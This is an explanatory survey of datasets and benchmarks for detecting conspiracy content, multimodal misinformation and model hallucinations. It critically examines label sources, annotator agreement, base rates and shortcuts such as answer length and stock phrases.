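Conspiracy theories can be hard to label as false because some alleged conspiracies turn out to be real. White House officials did conspire to cover up their part in the Watergate break-in, and anyone who said so in 1972 was right before the evidence was public. Other theories are too vague to check. If someone posts that "they" are hiding something, the post may contain no claim that a fact-checker could refute.

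Labeling texts as true or false would also mix up the truth of a theory with the accuracy of a text that mentions it. A news report on why people believe the moon landings were faked repeats a false claim but may be entirely accurate. Dataset builders therefore often label what the writer expresses, and annotators decide whether the writer believes in a conspiracy, whether or not it is real.

SemEval-2026 Task 10, a competition on conspiracy detection, uses a dataset of over 4,100 English texts from more than 190 Reddit communities. According to *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026), 35.3% of the texts are labeled "yes" (conspiratorial), 46.6% "no" and 18.1% "can't tell". Annotators also marked words that refer to parts of a typical conspiracy story: an actor, an action, a victim, an effect and the evidence.

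A text can have all of these parts without being conspiratorial. One example, labeled "no", reports that Germany upset other EU states by securing a disproportionately large share of vaccines. Germany is the actor and the other states are the victims, but the text cites a report and doesn't suggest a secret plot. An example labeled "yes" says "they" want people to believe that a man named Jeffrey killed himself while under suicide watch. Both texts accuse someone, so a detector that looked only for villains and victims would flag both.

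Teams could extract the marked words or classify the whole text. In *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, Macko (2026) classified the whole text by adapting a method for recognising machine-written text. He fine-tuned a language model to answer yes or no, and added training examples because the dataset is rather small. He concludes that the method also works for conspiracy detection. Because he trained the model anew on the Reddit texts, this doesn't mean that conspiratorial posts resemble machine-written ones.

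Macko describes the task both as detecting whether a comment expresses a conspiracy belief and as deciding whether it is conspiracy-related. A post that debunks a theory is conspiracy-related but doesn't express belief in it. Anyone using such a detector to moderate a forum would need to know which task it had learned, because a detector that had learned the second would also remove replies from people who dispute the theory.

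Nearly one text in five is in the "can't tell" group. If a yes/no test leaves these out, 43% of the remaining texts are conspiratorial, but the test also loses the texts that were hardest to judge, a limitation it shares with HaDes.

People disagree more about conspiracy labels than about factual claims. For *Conspiracy Frame* (2026), 13 master's and doctoral students from various fields labelled Telegram messages after an introduction to the topic. The dataset has 2,077 messages, 20.6% of them conspiratorial. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.41 across pairs of annotators, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some pairs agreed much more than others.

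If two annotators each call a fifth of the messages conspiratorial, a kappa of 0.41 means they agree on about 80% of all messages. But each would accept only about half of the messages the other called conspiratorial. A detector could therefore have low precision and recall against one annotator's labels and still agree with them as well as a second person would. This figure may not apply to the SemEval dataset, because the students worked under different conditions from the Reddit annotators and short chat messages may be harder to interpret.

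### Do models repeat conspiracy theories?

The Reddit and Telegram datasets test detectors, whereas *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether generators repeat popular falsehoods, including conspiracy theories. It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked "Who really caused 9/11?", GPT-3 answered that the US government did. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, it answered that global warming is a hoax.

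Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because they are probable given its training text. A popular conspiracy theory can be a probable answer to a suggestive question, so getting better at predicting web text could make a model less truthful. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, and the largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version answered that the mirror would shatter.

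The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Because refusals count as truthful, the answers were also rated on whether they were informative, and only 21% of the model's answers were both, compared with 87% of the person's. The model's score partly reflects how the questions were chosen. The researchers arrived at 437 of them after discarding questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 repeats false beliefs in ordinary use.

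Having people judge these answers was expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a detector called GPT-judge. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 22,400 answers labelled true or false. About 6,900 were reference answers that the researchers had written, and the rest were models' answers that people had judged. GPT-judge agreed with people on 90–96% of the answers from models whose answers were not in its training data.

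GPT-judge is accurate enough to rank most models, but it was trained on answers to the same 817 questions it was tested on. It could therefore have learned which answers about 9/11 are false without learning how to check a new conspiracy theory. When an outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, the researcher disagreed with the reference labels on 7%, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the researcher's mistakes.

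Bang and colleagues object more strongly. They examined answers from a large Llama 3.1 model that differed from the reference answers, and found that some of the reference answers were wrong. They also found that the multiple-choice scoring, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, penalises models too heavily. Some questions have answers that change over time, so a model can lose points for an answer that is currently correct.

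They also classify TruthfulQA as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because by their definition a model that repeats a conspiracy theory from its training data isn't hallucinating.

Leakage is the more practical problem. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Bang and colleagues report that they have entered models' training data and that the benchmark is now saturated. A model may have learned the approved answer to "Who really caused 9/11?" from the benchmark and still repeat a theory that isn't in it. To check for this, researchers would need new questions, preferably about theories that spread after the model's training ended.

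## How is false content tested when images are involved?

AVeriTeC left out claims that depend on images. But *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 80% of online claims combine text with images or other media. Images create two problems for detectors. A person can pair a picture with a text so that the two mislead together, which researchers call multimodal misinformation. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, can also describe something that its image doesn't show, which is a hallucination relative to the image.

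The two tasks require different information. A detector needs only the picture to check whether a cat mentioned in the caption is there, but it usually needs information about where a photograph of a flood came from to detect that it is ten years old.

### Genuine photographs that mislead

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a railway bridge that collapsed into water. People shared it as a scene from the war in Ukraine in 2022, but fact-checkers traced it to the Russian region of Murmansk in June 2020. The photograph is real, so a program that looks for edited images would find nothing wrong.

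Pairing a true caption with an authentic photograph can also imply a false claim. The researchers put the accurate caption about Murmansk under a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge in Chile, and a reader will assume that the photograph shows the event in the caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues call such pairs "out-of-context", and they call a real photograph with a false caption "miscaptioned".

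### Swapping news photographs

*NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) automatically created out-of-context pairs from captions and photographs published by the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. For each caption, software searched for a replacement photograph from another story, relying mainly on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and on tools that compare captions, people and scenes. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami, the replacements included photographs of a flood in New York, a highway in Chile that an earthquake had destroyed, and the president of a Japanese company, though the last would probably fool few readers.

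Random replacements would have been much easier to spot. When Luo and colleagues mixed the right photograph with four random ones, CLIP picked the right one 97% of the time. They therefore selected replacements so that CLIP would pick the original over the replacement only half the time. Each caption appears once with its original photograph and once with a replacement, so a model cannot infer the label from the text alone.

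The full dataset has about 988,000 pairs, but researchers usually test on a smaller version of 85,360 pairs that mixes the different kinds of replacement equally. *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025), for example, uses this smaller version.

The label records whether the photograph originally appeared with the caption, but a mismatched pair isn't always misleading. Another photograph of the same politician may suit a general caption as well as the original did. Luo and colleagues filtered out many such captions, then had five people judge each of 200 pairs. All five accepted 31 of the 100 mismatched pairs as genuine. The researchers estimate that extra knowledge, such as who is in the picture, would let people judge about two-thirds of these correctly. The remaining ten or so may not misrepresent anything.

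On average, people judged 66% of the image-caption pairs correctly. They were right about 96% of the original pairs but only 35% of the mismatched ones. They were asked whether the image *could* belong to the caption, and they weren't allowed to search the web. The wording may explain part of the low score, because "yes" is a reasonable answer for any plausible mismatch.

A detector based on CLIP also scored about 66%, where chance is 50%. Later detectors do better. On the part of the dataset that matches photographs by comparing captions, Luo and colleagues' best accuracy was 72%. Two years later, a detector that Papadopoulos and colleagues built from a larger version of CLIP reached 84%. Many recent detectors also receive evidence from the web, including captions that appear with the same photograph elsewhere. This is closer to real fact-checking, but it is a different task from judging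 the pair alone.

### Labels from Reddit

For *r/Fakeddit*, Nakamura, Levy and Wang (2019) collected over a million Reddit posts and labeled each one by the forum where it appeared. A post from a forum for edited pictures counts as "manipulated content", and a post from a satirical forum counts as satire. This method, called distant supervision, makes a huge dataset practical because nobody has to check the posts one by one. About 681,000 posts have both an image and text, and 61% of those have a label that counts as misleading.

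The forum where a post appeared is a poor guide to whether it is misinformation. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 300 samples and judged that only about 14% misled through the combination of image and text. Another 41% were manipulated images, and about 40% were mostly memes, visual jokes and objects that look like faces. The researchers note that these are rough estimates. But even if the true share were double the 14% estimate, most of the "misleading" posts wouldn't need a detector that compares the image with the text.

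Papadopoulos and colleagues trained several versions of a detector on Fakeddit. The version that used both image and text reached 94.5% accuracy on Fakeddit's own test set, compared with 90.9% for text alone and 90.1% for images alone. The same combined version scored 52.5% on COSMOS, a balanced set of image-text pairs from news outlets and the fact-checking website Snopes, where guessing would score 50%. The detector had presumably learned to recognise what people post on different forums, which does little to help it identify false news captions.

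### Several kinds of falsehood at once

A real system won't know in advance whether the text, the image or their combination is false. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MMFakeBench*, therefore put all three kinds in one dataset of 11,000 pairs:

- **False text (30%):** rumours from fact-checking websites, altered Wikipedia claims from FEVER, and rumours by ChatGPT, each with a picture that seems to support it.
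- **False image (10%):** true text with an edited or generated picture. One caption is about scenic boats on the Thames, and the picture shows the Queen's face in the river.
- **Mismatch (30%):** swapped photographs from NewsCLIPpings, and pairs in which an edit to the text or the image makes them disagree.
- **Genuine pairs (30%):** photographs and text from news outlets, Reddit and COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions.

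The labels come from the older datasets or from how the researchers made each item. Volunteers also selected 550 manipulated pictures from Fakeddit that conflict with the facts, leaving out edits that only change how a picture looks.

Liu and colleagues tested 15 vision-language models, including GPT-4V, and six specialised detectors. They found the specialised detectors generalised poorly, while the vision-language models did better but still had much room for improvement. Because 70% of the pairs are false, a detector that labelled every pair false would be 70% accurate.

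The mixture of sources also creates a shortcut for detectors. Altered Wikipedia sentences appear only among the false pairs, and none of the genuine pairs come from FEVER, so a detector could learn that a short encyclopedic sentence in this dataset is always false. It could learn the same about generated pictures, which also appear only in false pairs. Liu and colleagues tested the models without training them on the dataset, so this matters less for their results than for a detector trained on it.

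### Detectors that ignore half of the pair

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied this kind of shortcut in two older datasets and found that a detector given only the image or only the text could score higher than detectors given both. On VMU-Twitter, a set of tweets with images, their image-only detector had an accuracy of 83.7%. Two versions that also read the tweets scored 80.5% and 79.7%, and the best earlier detector with both inputs scored 83.1%. On COSMOS, their best text-only detector scored 72.6%, while the versions that also saw the image scored 66.9% and 61.8%.

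They give two main reasons. First, in many items, only the text or only the image matters. A claim that dead people voted, for example, might come with a stock picture of an election, and a detector could judge the claim without the picture. Second, VMU-Twitter has over 16,000 training tweets but only 410 training images, so the same image appears many times with different text, and a detector can learn to ignore the text.

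The researchers built VERITE to prevent this. They started with fact-checks from Snopes and Reuters and excluded claims in which the image was only decoration. They removed giveaway words such as "supposedly" and rewrote the true and false captions in the same style. For each photograph, they then made up to three pairs:

1. the photograph with its true caption (338 pairs)
2. the same photograph with the false caption (338 pairs)
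3. the true caption with a similar photograph from somewhere else (324 pairs)

The photograph of the bridge in Murmansk and its true caption therefore each appear once in a true pair and once in a false one. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this "modality balancing", where a modality is a type of input such as text or images.

The balancing limits how well a detector can do with only text or only images, but such a detector can still beat chance. A text-only detector that identified every false caption still could not determine whether the true captions had the right photographs. If it labelled them all as correctly matched, it would classify 67.6% of the 1,000 pairs correctly. A perfect image-only detector would reach 66.2%. Real detectors score well below these limits. The best one scored 43.7% with text alone and 34.8% with images alone, compared with 52.1% with both and about 33% for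 guessing.

The balance also depends on keeping all three groups together. When the researchers tested only true pairs against miscaptioned ones, a text-only detector scored 64.8%, slightly better than any version that also used the image. That test left out true captions paired with the wrong photograph, so a detector could rely on suspicious wording alone.

People may not notice this kind of shortcut by reading the items. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had three annotators judge 300 items each from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. They considered about three-quarters of the items from each dataset balanced, meaning that neither the image nor the text was decisive alone. Yet text alone was enough for 91% accuracy on Fakeddit, possibly because a caption can reveal which forum it came from even when it doesn't show whether it is true.

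Lin and colleagues also tried to find one-sided items automatically by combining three methods of measuring how much a detector relied on each input. The combined method matched the annotators on 79% of the Fakeddit sample and 83% of the MMFakeBench sample. Labeling every item balanced would have matched them on 75% and 74%, so the method is still a weak substitute for human checks.

### Real image claims with evidence

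AVerImaTeC applies AVeriTeC's method of questions, answers and verdicts to 1,297 claims from fact-checking articles, each with one or more images.

The fact-checkers used reverse image search, which finds web pages with the same or a similar picture, for about two-thirds of the test claims. They used written evidence for 85%. Only 1.6% of the annotators' answers are images, so people apparently check misleading photographs mostly by reading about them.

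Six teams entered the final round of the 2026 competition. As in AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, a verdict counted only with suitable evidence, but the threshold was lower (0.3), so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. These are the results for the three best teams and the organisers' own system:

| System | Main model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.7% |
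| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 34.7% |
| Organisers' system | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% |

The first two teams are only three claims apart on a test of 352. The third team also had a strong model, but it aimed for low cost. Its system makes one model query per claim and one reverse image search per image (*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, 2026). The difference between 35% and 54% is therefore probably due more to finding evidence than to the model. HUMANE, for instance, collected the web pages again with better software and obtained 24% more text about the claims.

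The annotators labelled 78% of the test claims "refuted", so a system that always gave that verdict would be right 78% of the time. That is higher than the score of the winner, HUMANE, but the score only counts a verdict if it comes with suitable evidence. The main results therefore don't show whether HUMANE's verdicts were more accurate than always answering "refuted". HUMANE's system received no credit on any of the claims labelled "not enough evidence".

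The scoring of evidence is also fairly unreliable. Cao and colleagues had participants rate how well samples of the systems' evidence covered the annotators' evidence. The correlation between two human raters was 0.50, but between the automatic score and the human ratings it was only 0.31, and for HUMANE, the winner, it was 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, while the annotators' evidence sometimes included the image from the claim, which the raters often thought was unnecessary to repeat. HUMANE may therefore have deserved a different score, though the human ratings put the teams in mostly the same order.

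The datasets differ most in where their labels come from:

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Share false or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings (balanced version) | 85,360 pairs | Automatic swapping of photographs | 50% |
| Fakeddit | 680,798 posts with image and text | The forum of the post | 61% |
| MMFakeBench | 11,000 pairs | Older datasets and deliberate alteration | 70% |
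| VERITE | 1,000 pairs | Fact-checks, plus swapped photographs | 66% |
| AVerImaTeC | 1,297 claims | Annotators using fact-checks and web evidence | 78% refuted in the test set |

Unlike AVerImaTeC, which always supplies a claim to check, *EviScene* (2026) starts from a picture without a caption and tests whether the situation shown has factual support. Its system inspects the image, searches the web and compares the picture with others. Starting is harder because the system has no claim on which to base its search.

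### Objects that aren't in the picture

In the other task, the image is the reference for checking a model's text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" This format avoids two problems with earlier tests, which had models describe an image freely and then counted the objects they invented. The results of those tests changed with the wording of the instruction and favoured short descriptions.

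Half of the questions are about objects in the picture. The other half are about absent objects, which POPE chooses in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture. A photograph of a laid table without a fork might lead to a question about a fork, and a model that relies on what tables usually look like will answer yes. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions about images from three collections.

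Researchers still use POPE, but models can be trained for it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains models on about 160,000 questions of the same form, with images from COCO, one of POPE's sources, and reports higher accuracy as a sign of fewer hallucinations. Some of the gain could come from practice with the question format. A second experiment provides better evidence, because the method also raised POPE accuracy after training on a different task.

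### One caption with three errors

POPE covers only one type of error. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog sitting beside a red bicycle, and a model writes, "A black dog sits on a red bicycle near a cat." The caption makes these claims:

| Claim | Label | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Correct | – |
| The dog is black | False | Attribute |
| There is a bicycle | Correct | – |
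| The bicycle is red | Correct | – |
| The dog is on the bicycle | False | Relation |
| There is a cat | False | Object |

An attribute error gives a real object the wrong property, and a relation error misstates how real objects relate to each other. Since there is no cat, "near a cat" counts only as an object error. A POPE question about the cat could reveal that error, but a model would correctly answer "yes" to questions about the dog and the bicycle, so the other two errors would be missed.

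MHaluBench labels individual claims like those in the table, so its users can check whether a detector objected to the cat or, mistakenly, to the red bicycle. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the dataset, which also includes errors in reading text within a picture and statements that conflict with facts about the world. The dataset therefore covers both faithfulness and factuality. It also labels claims for models that generate pictures from text, where the picture may leave out or change what the text asked for.

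The paper's own detector uses external tools to check the claims. Another detector turns the objects and their relations into a graph and has a language model judge the inconsistencies. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) reports that the graph method beats the baselines on MHaluBench, but that detectors of this kind depend on other models and run inefficiently. For example, if the object-detection tool misses a bicycle that is in the image, the detector may flag a correct claim about it.

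### Hal-Eval's generated errors

*Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth type of error, event hallucination, in which a model invents an object and then a story about it. For example, one model described a picture of zebras and added a kangaroo that was hopping nearby and seemed to be looking for food.

GPT-4 rewrote correct captions of 10,000 images, producing a version with each type of error. Models then had to classify captions as accurate or inaccurate descriptions of their images. Unlike HaluEval's builders, Jiang and colleagues describe checking the results. About 30% of the first annotations didn't meet their standards. After GPT-4 cleaned the annotations, a manual check found that over 97% met them.

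Jiang and colleagues also wanted to detect errors in descriptions that models write themselves. They had GPT-4 produce 130,000 training examples in the same way, each with an image, a correct caption and a false one. They then trained a cheaper language model on these examples and used it to alter captions for another two million images. They used this data to train Hal-Evaluator, a detector based on the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5. Without needing a reference caption, it checks an image's description for hallucinations, identifies their type and the wrong words, and writes a correction.

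Hal-Evaluator recognised the generated errors better than GPT-4V did, but it had been trained on errors made by the same procedure, so a comparison with human judgements of natural errors is more informative. Fifteen annotators judged three models' descriptions of 50 images. Hal-Evaluator's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with theirs, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4V. A correlation of this size makes a detector useful for comparing models on thousands of images, but not accurate enough to trust on a single description.

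The table compares how well three models recognised false captions of COCO images with how often Hal-Evaluator found no errors in the models' own descriptions.

| Model | Accuracy on given captions | Short descriptions without errors | Long descriptions without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 84–86% | 93% | 78% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 55–63% | 56% | 45% |
| InstructBLIP | about 50% | 89% | 36% |

InstructBLIP accepted nearly every caption, true or false, so it showed no ability to recognise errors in this test. Yet its own short descriptions, of about ten tokens, were nearly as free of errors as GPT-4V's. When it wrote about 80 tokens, the share without errors fell to 36%, and about half of the faulty descriptions contained event hallucinations. As with HaluEval, a model's score at detecting errors is a poor guide to how many it makes in its own writing, and the length of the text can matter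 more than the choice of model.

The accuracies should be read with some caution, because one of GPT-4V's published F1 scores is impossible. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both, but the published score is 87.2%, with a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 80.5%.

### Does one skill help with the other?

The best AVerImaTeC systems, using models from 2025, score about 54%, while GPT-4V, a much older model, scores about 85% on Hal-Eval's captions. AVerImaTeC has four verdicts and requires evidence, while Hal-Eval has two answers and a baseline of 50%, so the gap doesn't show that describing pictures is easier than checking claims about them. Newer vision-language models would presumably do better on both.

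None of these works tests whether training a model to avoid hallucinations also helps it recognise misleading pairs, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues came closest by adding their generated errors to LLaVA 1.5's training data. The model then improved on another hallucination test and slightly on general questions about images (from 78.5% to 79.3% on one benchmark). Researchers have also used M-HalDetect, a set of labelled image descriptions, to build a reward for training generators. Both experiments deal only with describing what a picture shows.

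Luo and colleagues' results suggest that describing what a photograph shows and knowing the names that go with it are skills that only partly overlap. A model can describe a collapsed bridge, for example, without knowing whether it is in Murmansk or Chile. The team tested VisualBERT, a vision-language model that had learned from captions without any names. It scored about ten points lower than CLIP on the kinds of swapped photographs for which names matter. Training it on news captions with names instead raised its accuracy by three to five points.

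A model that does well on POPE would probably have an advantage on the edited pairs in MMFakeBench, and much less of one on its swapped news photographs or rumours. Many of the edited pairs use everyday COCO photographs with an object changed in either the caption or the picture, so the mismatch is visible. Researchers could test this prediction by reporting MMFakeBench results for each group alongside the same models' POPE scores.

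## Do high benchmark scores show that a detector recognises falsehood?

A detector could do well on HaluEval's questions by measuring the length of each answer. The false answers reportedly average 66 characters and the correct ones 14, probably because ChatGPT often wrote a sentence where the correct answer is just a name or a date. A rule that flagged every answer longer than 40 characters, halfway between the averages, would flag a typical false answer and pass a typical correct one without using the question or the supporting text. It would still make mistakes, such as passing "U.S. Highway 70", the false answer in HaluEval's own instructions, which is as short as the correct "U.S. Highway 60".

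The averages don't show how common such mistakes are. But length may help explain why the DeBERTa detector trained on HaluEval hardly needed the supporting passage to judge answers to questions.

### Length and stock phrases

HaluEval isn't the only dataset with this weakness. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured answer length in PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about financial documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the faithful and the false answers. These are the lengths in words, over 15,443 pairs of answers to the same questions:

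| Answers | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |
| Faithful | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |

A rule that flagged answers of more than 55 words would catch about three-quarters of the false answers and wrongly flag about a quarter of the faithful ones, so its accuracy would be around 75%. Flagging answers of 28 words or more would work better, because every false answer has at least 28 words and at least half of the faithful ones have fewer. This rule would catch every false answer, with an accuracy of at least 75% and an F1 of at least 80%, without using the financial documents.

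Chen, Zhu and Wang also had a language model write false answers of nine kinds, such as wrong numbers and invented regulations, and tested an LLM-based detector on them. The detector was 80.2% accurate, but flagging every answer as false would have scored higher, because 3,654 of the 4,085 usable answers (89%) counted as false after a separate check. The detector missed only 5% of the regulatory errors but 47% of the errors written in PHANTOM's original style. The answers it missed also tended to differ more from the correct ones than the answers it caught. A revised detector reached 95.6%, but it is instructed to compare each answer with the correct one, which wouldn't be available in everyday use.

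A stock phrase can reveal the label too. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of answers that models write after using a tool, such as a program that converts colour codes. In one class of error, the model offers to do something that none of its tools can do, such as make a booking. During quality checks, the researchers found that 99.0% of these errors ended with a question beginning "Would you like", so a detector could have found nearly all of them from those three words.

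They replaced the phrase with other wordings. They also put the same kinds of offer into correct answers and added the tools those offers require, so that the detector has to check which tools are available.

Length was another clue in the same dataset, because answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and answers with omissions were shorter. Ivanov and colleagues created correct counterparts to such answers by keeping the same text and changing the tool's output. For example, if an answer had added an unsupported fact, the new output contained that fact. The symmetric test set for FEVER and the balanced pairs in VERITE use much the same remedy.

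After these repairs, a small Qwen model trained on ToolHACE had an average F1 of 95% for classifying answers, compared with 72% for the same model trained on RAGTruth and 65% for GPT-4o without training. The 95% may reflect an ability to compare answers with tool output, but most of the errors are still induced, and other regularities may remain. Training a detector on the answers alone would be a good way to check whether such regularities explain the score.

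Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, reviewed the datasets used in earlier work and rejected most of them as too easy or too unlike practical use. They said that older, weaker models often made extreme errors that were easy to spot. Their replacement, RealHall, combines questions about Covid-19, passages that require arithmetic, trivia questions and ordinary requests to a chatbot.

Two Galileo researchers tested their own detector on RealHall, where it had an average AUROC of 0.78. The best published method they compared it with reached 0.67, and another, GPTScore, reached 0.52, barely above chance. Galileo uses the winning detector in its product, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

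### The same training on natural errors

TRIVIA+ allows a more direct comparison between induced and natural errors. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, began with seven properties that they think a detection dataset should have:

1. errors that models made while answering normally
2. test labels checked by people
3. long source texts
4. training labels that include realistic mistakes
5. both contradictions and unsupported additions
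6. answers from several generators
7. questions from several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier datasets the team reviewed has all seven properties. TRIVIA+ does, which is unsurprising because the same team created it and wrote the list. The fourth property is more useful for studying how detectors learn than for judging whether they work. But the first two seem essential, and HaluEval's questions have neither.

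TRIVIA+ takes its questions and source texts from five existing datasets, which cover trivia, web searches, Covid-19 research and arithmetic based on a passage. A large commercial model, which the researchers say they can't name for legal reasons, answered the questions first. The researchers kept questions for which its answer shared very few words with the correct one, expecting to find more errors among them. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then answered the same questions. Of the 3,224 answers in the final dataset, 35% are unfaithful. The rate is 18% for the commercial model and just over 40% for each of the other two.

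Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (making no claim relevant to the question). In one example, the source gives the dates of the Battle of Gettysburg and says it had the most casualties of the war. The answer gives the right dates but adds that there were over 50,000 casualties. The source gives no casualty figure, so the sentence is labelled "not mentioned" and the whole answer counts as unfaithful, whether or not the figure is correct.

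For the second round of labelling, the researchers removed several annotators whose work looked unreliable. They identified these annotators with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from their pattern of agreement with the others. Three of the remaining annotators then labelled each answer. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.46, lower than the 0.68 for FEVER, perhaps because the long sources made labelling hard.

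Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B as a detector on each dataset and tested it on held-out answers from the same dataset. The table also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM judge that was not trained on these datasets. It also shows the F1 a detector would get by flagging every answer, calculated from the share of false answers in each test.

| Test set | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, AUROC | LLM judge, F1 | Flagging everything, F1 |
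|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.617 | about 0.31 |
| TRIVIA+ | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.694 | about 0.52 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on HaluEval's induced errors and much worse on natural ones. The judge did worse than the fine-tuned detector on HaluEval, as expected if the dataset contains shortcuts. A judge that isn't trained on the labels can't learn that long answers there are usually false. In a plot of the texts' language-model representations, HaluEval's false answers were also separate from the true ones, while the natural errors in the other two datasets were mixed in with the true answers.

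By AUROC, RAGTruth is roughly midway in difficulty between HaluEval and TRIVIA+. Its F1 score makes it look as hard as TRIVIA+, but RAGTruth has far fewer false answers, which lowers F1. The amount of training data may also explain some of the differences, since HaluEval supplied 20,000 answers and TRIVIA+ only 3,224 for training and testing together. All three F1 scores for the fine-tuned detector are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold using the test answers.

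The three detectors were also trained separately, so the results don't show how a detector trained on HaluEval would perform on RAGTruth. Chen and colleagues leave that test to future work.

They conclude that detectors have ample room to improve on natural errors. That is probably true of RAGTruth, but the case is weaker for TRIVIA+. The best detector there, SelfCheckGPT with Claude, was 75.7% accurate, which is close to the roughly 77% that individual annotators achieved after training. Measuring further progress would require labels considerably more reliable than any one annotator's.

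### Long source texts

All the detectors had lower F1 scores on TRIVIA+ when the source was longer than 5,000 characters:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | Over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.504 |

The judge's F1 is lower on long sources, which may reflect a smaller share of unfaithful answers rather than greater difficulty, as Chen and colleagues suggest it does. Of the answers with long sources, 28% are unfaithful, compared with 40% of those with short ones, and F1 falls with this base rate. If the judge caught the same share of unfaithful answers and raised false alarms at the same rate for every length, its F1 would still fall from about 0.73 to 0.64. The actual fall was almost the same size, so the judge may have performed equally well on both.

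The base rate explains less than half of the other two declines. The fine-tuned detector was also trained without the longest 16% of the examples, to save memory, so its training data included few very long sources.

Length can also stop a detector from running. ReDeEP, which reads Llama 2's activations as it processes the source and answer, ran out of memory on 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with the smaller Llama 2 model and 22% with the larger. The researchers gave those answers a neutral score. ReDeEP's AUROC was about 0.60 on TRIVIA+, compared with 0.73 to 0.74 on RAGTruth's responses.

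### Does the prompt contain the answer?

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue more broadly that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the reported progress in detection. They tested 22 methods on six datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B as their main model. Most of the methods try to detect errors from a model's activations or the probabilities it gives to words, and several are probes, small classifiers trained on activations.

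They say that four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put the correct answer in the prompt alongside the false one. A detector might then appear to recognise hallucination when it is only responding to differences in wording. To measure this, they built a text baseline that scores how similar two answers are in word choice. It reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval without access to the model.

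In HaluEval's main test, Li and colleagues showed the model one answer at a time. They showed it the correct and hallucinated answers together only in an extra experiment, where ChatGPT did no better than chance on question answering. Having both answers in the prompt therefore doesn't automatically make the task easy.

The baseline is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it uses the correct answer. The published formula compares the false answer with the correct one, so presumably the program compares each answer it classifies with the correct one. If so, a true answer is compared with itself and gets the highest possible similarity, while "U.S. Highway 70" gets a lower one. This comparison would separate true answers from false ones even in a dataset without any shortcuts. A fairer baseline would use only the answer it has to classify, like the models that classified FEVER's claims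 without evidence.

A second experiment by Hussain and Kantarcioglu provides better evidence. Their own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but only 0.62 when a model answered the questions freely. The 0.96 is therefore a poor guide to how well DRIFT finds natural errors. But the experiment changed both the prompt and the errors, so it can't show whether the higher score came from a leaked answer or from false answers that were easy to recognise for another reason, such as length.

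Going by these results, a leaked answer can't explain the past success of most of the established methods either. Of the 14 tested, 13 scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval, close to chance, so they gained almost nothing from the correct answer if it was in the prompt.

The researchers treat the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as free of the problem because models supposedly wrote the answers freely. DRIFT and an older probe, SAPLMA, both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, and the paper presents these scores as real detection.

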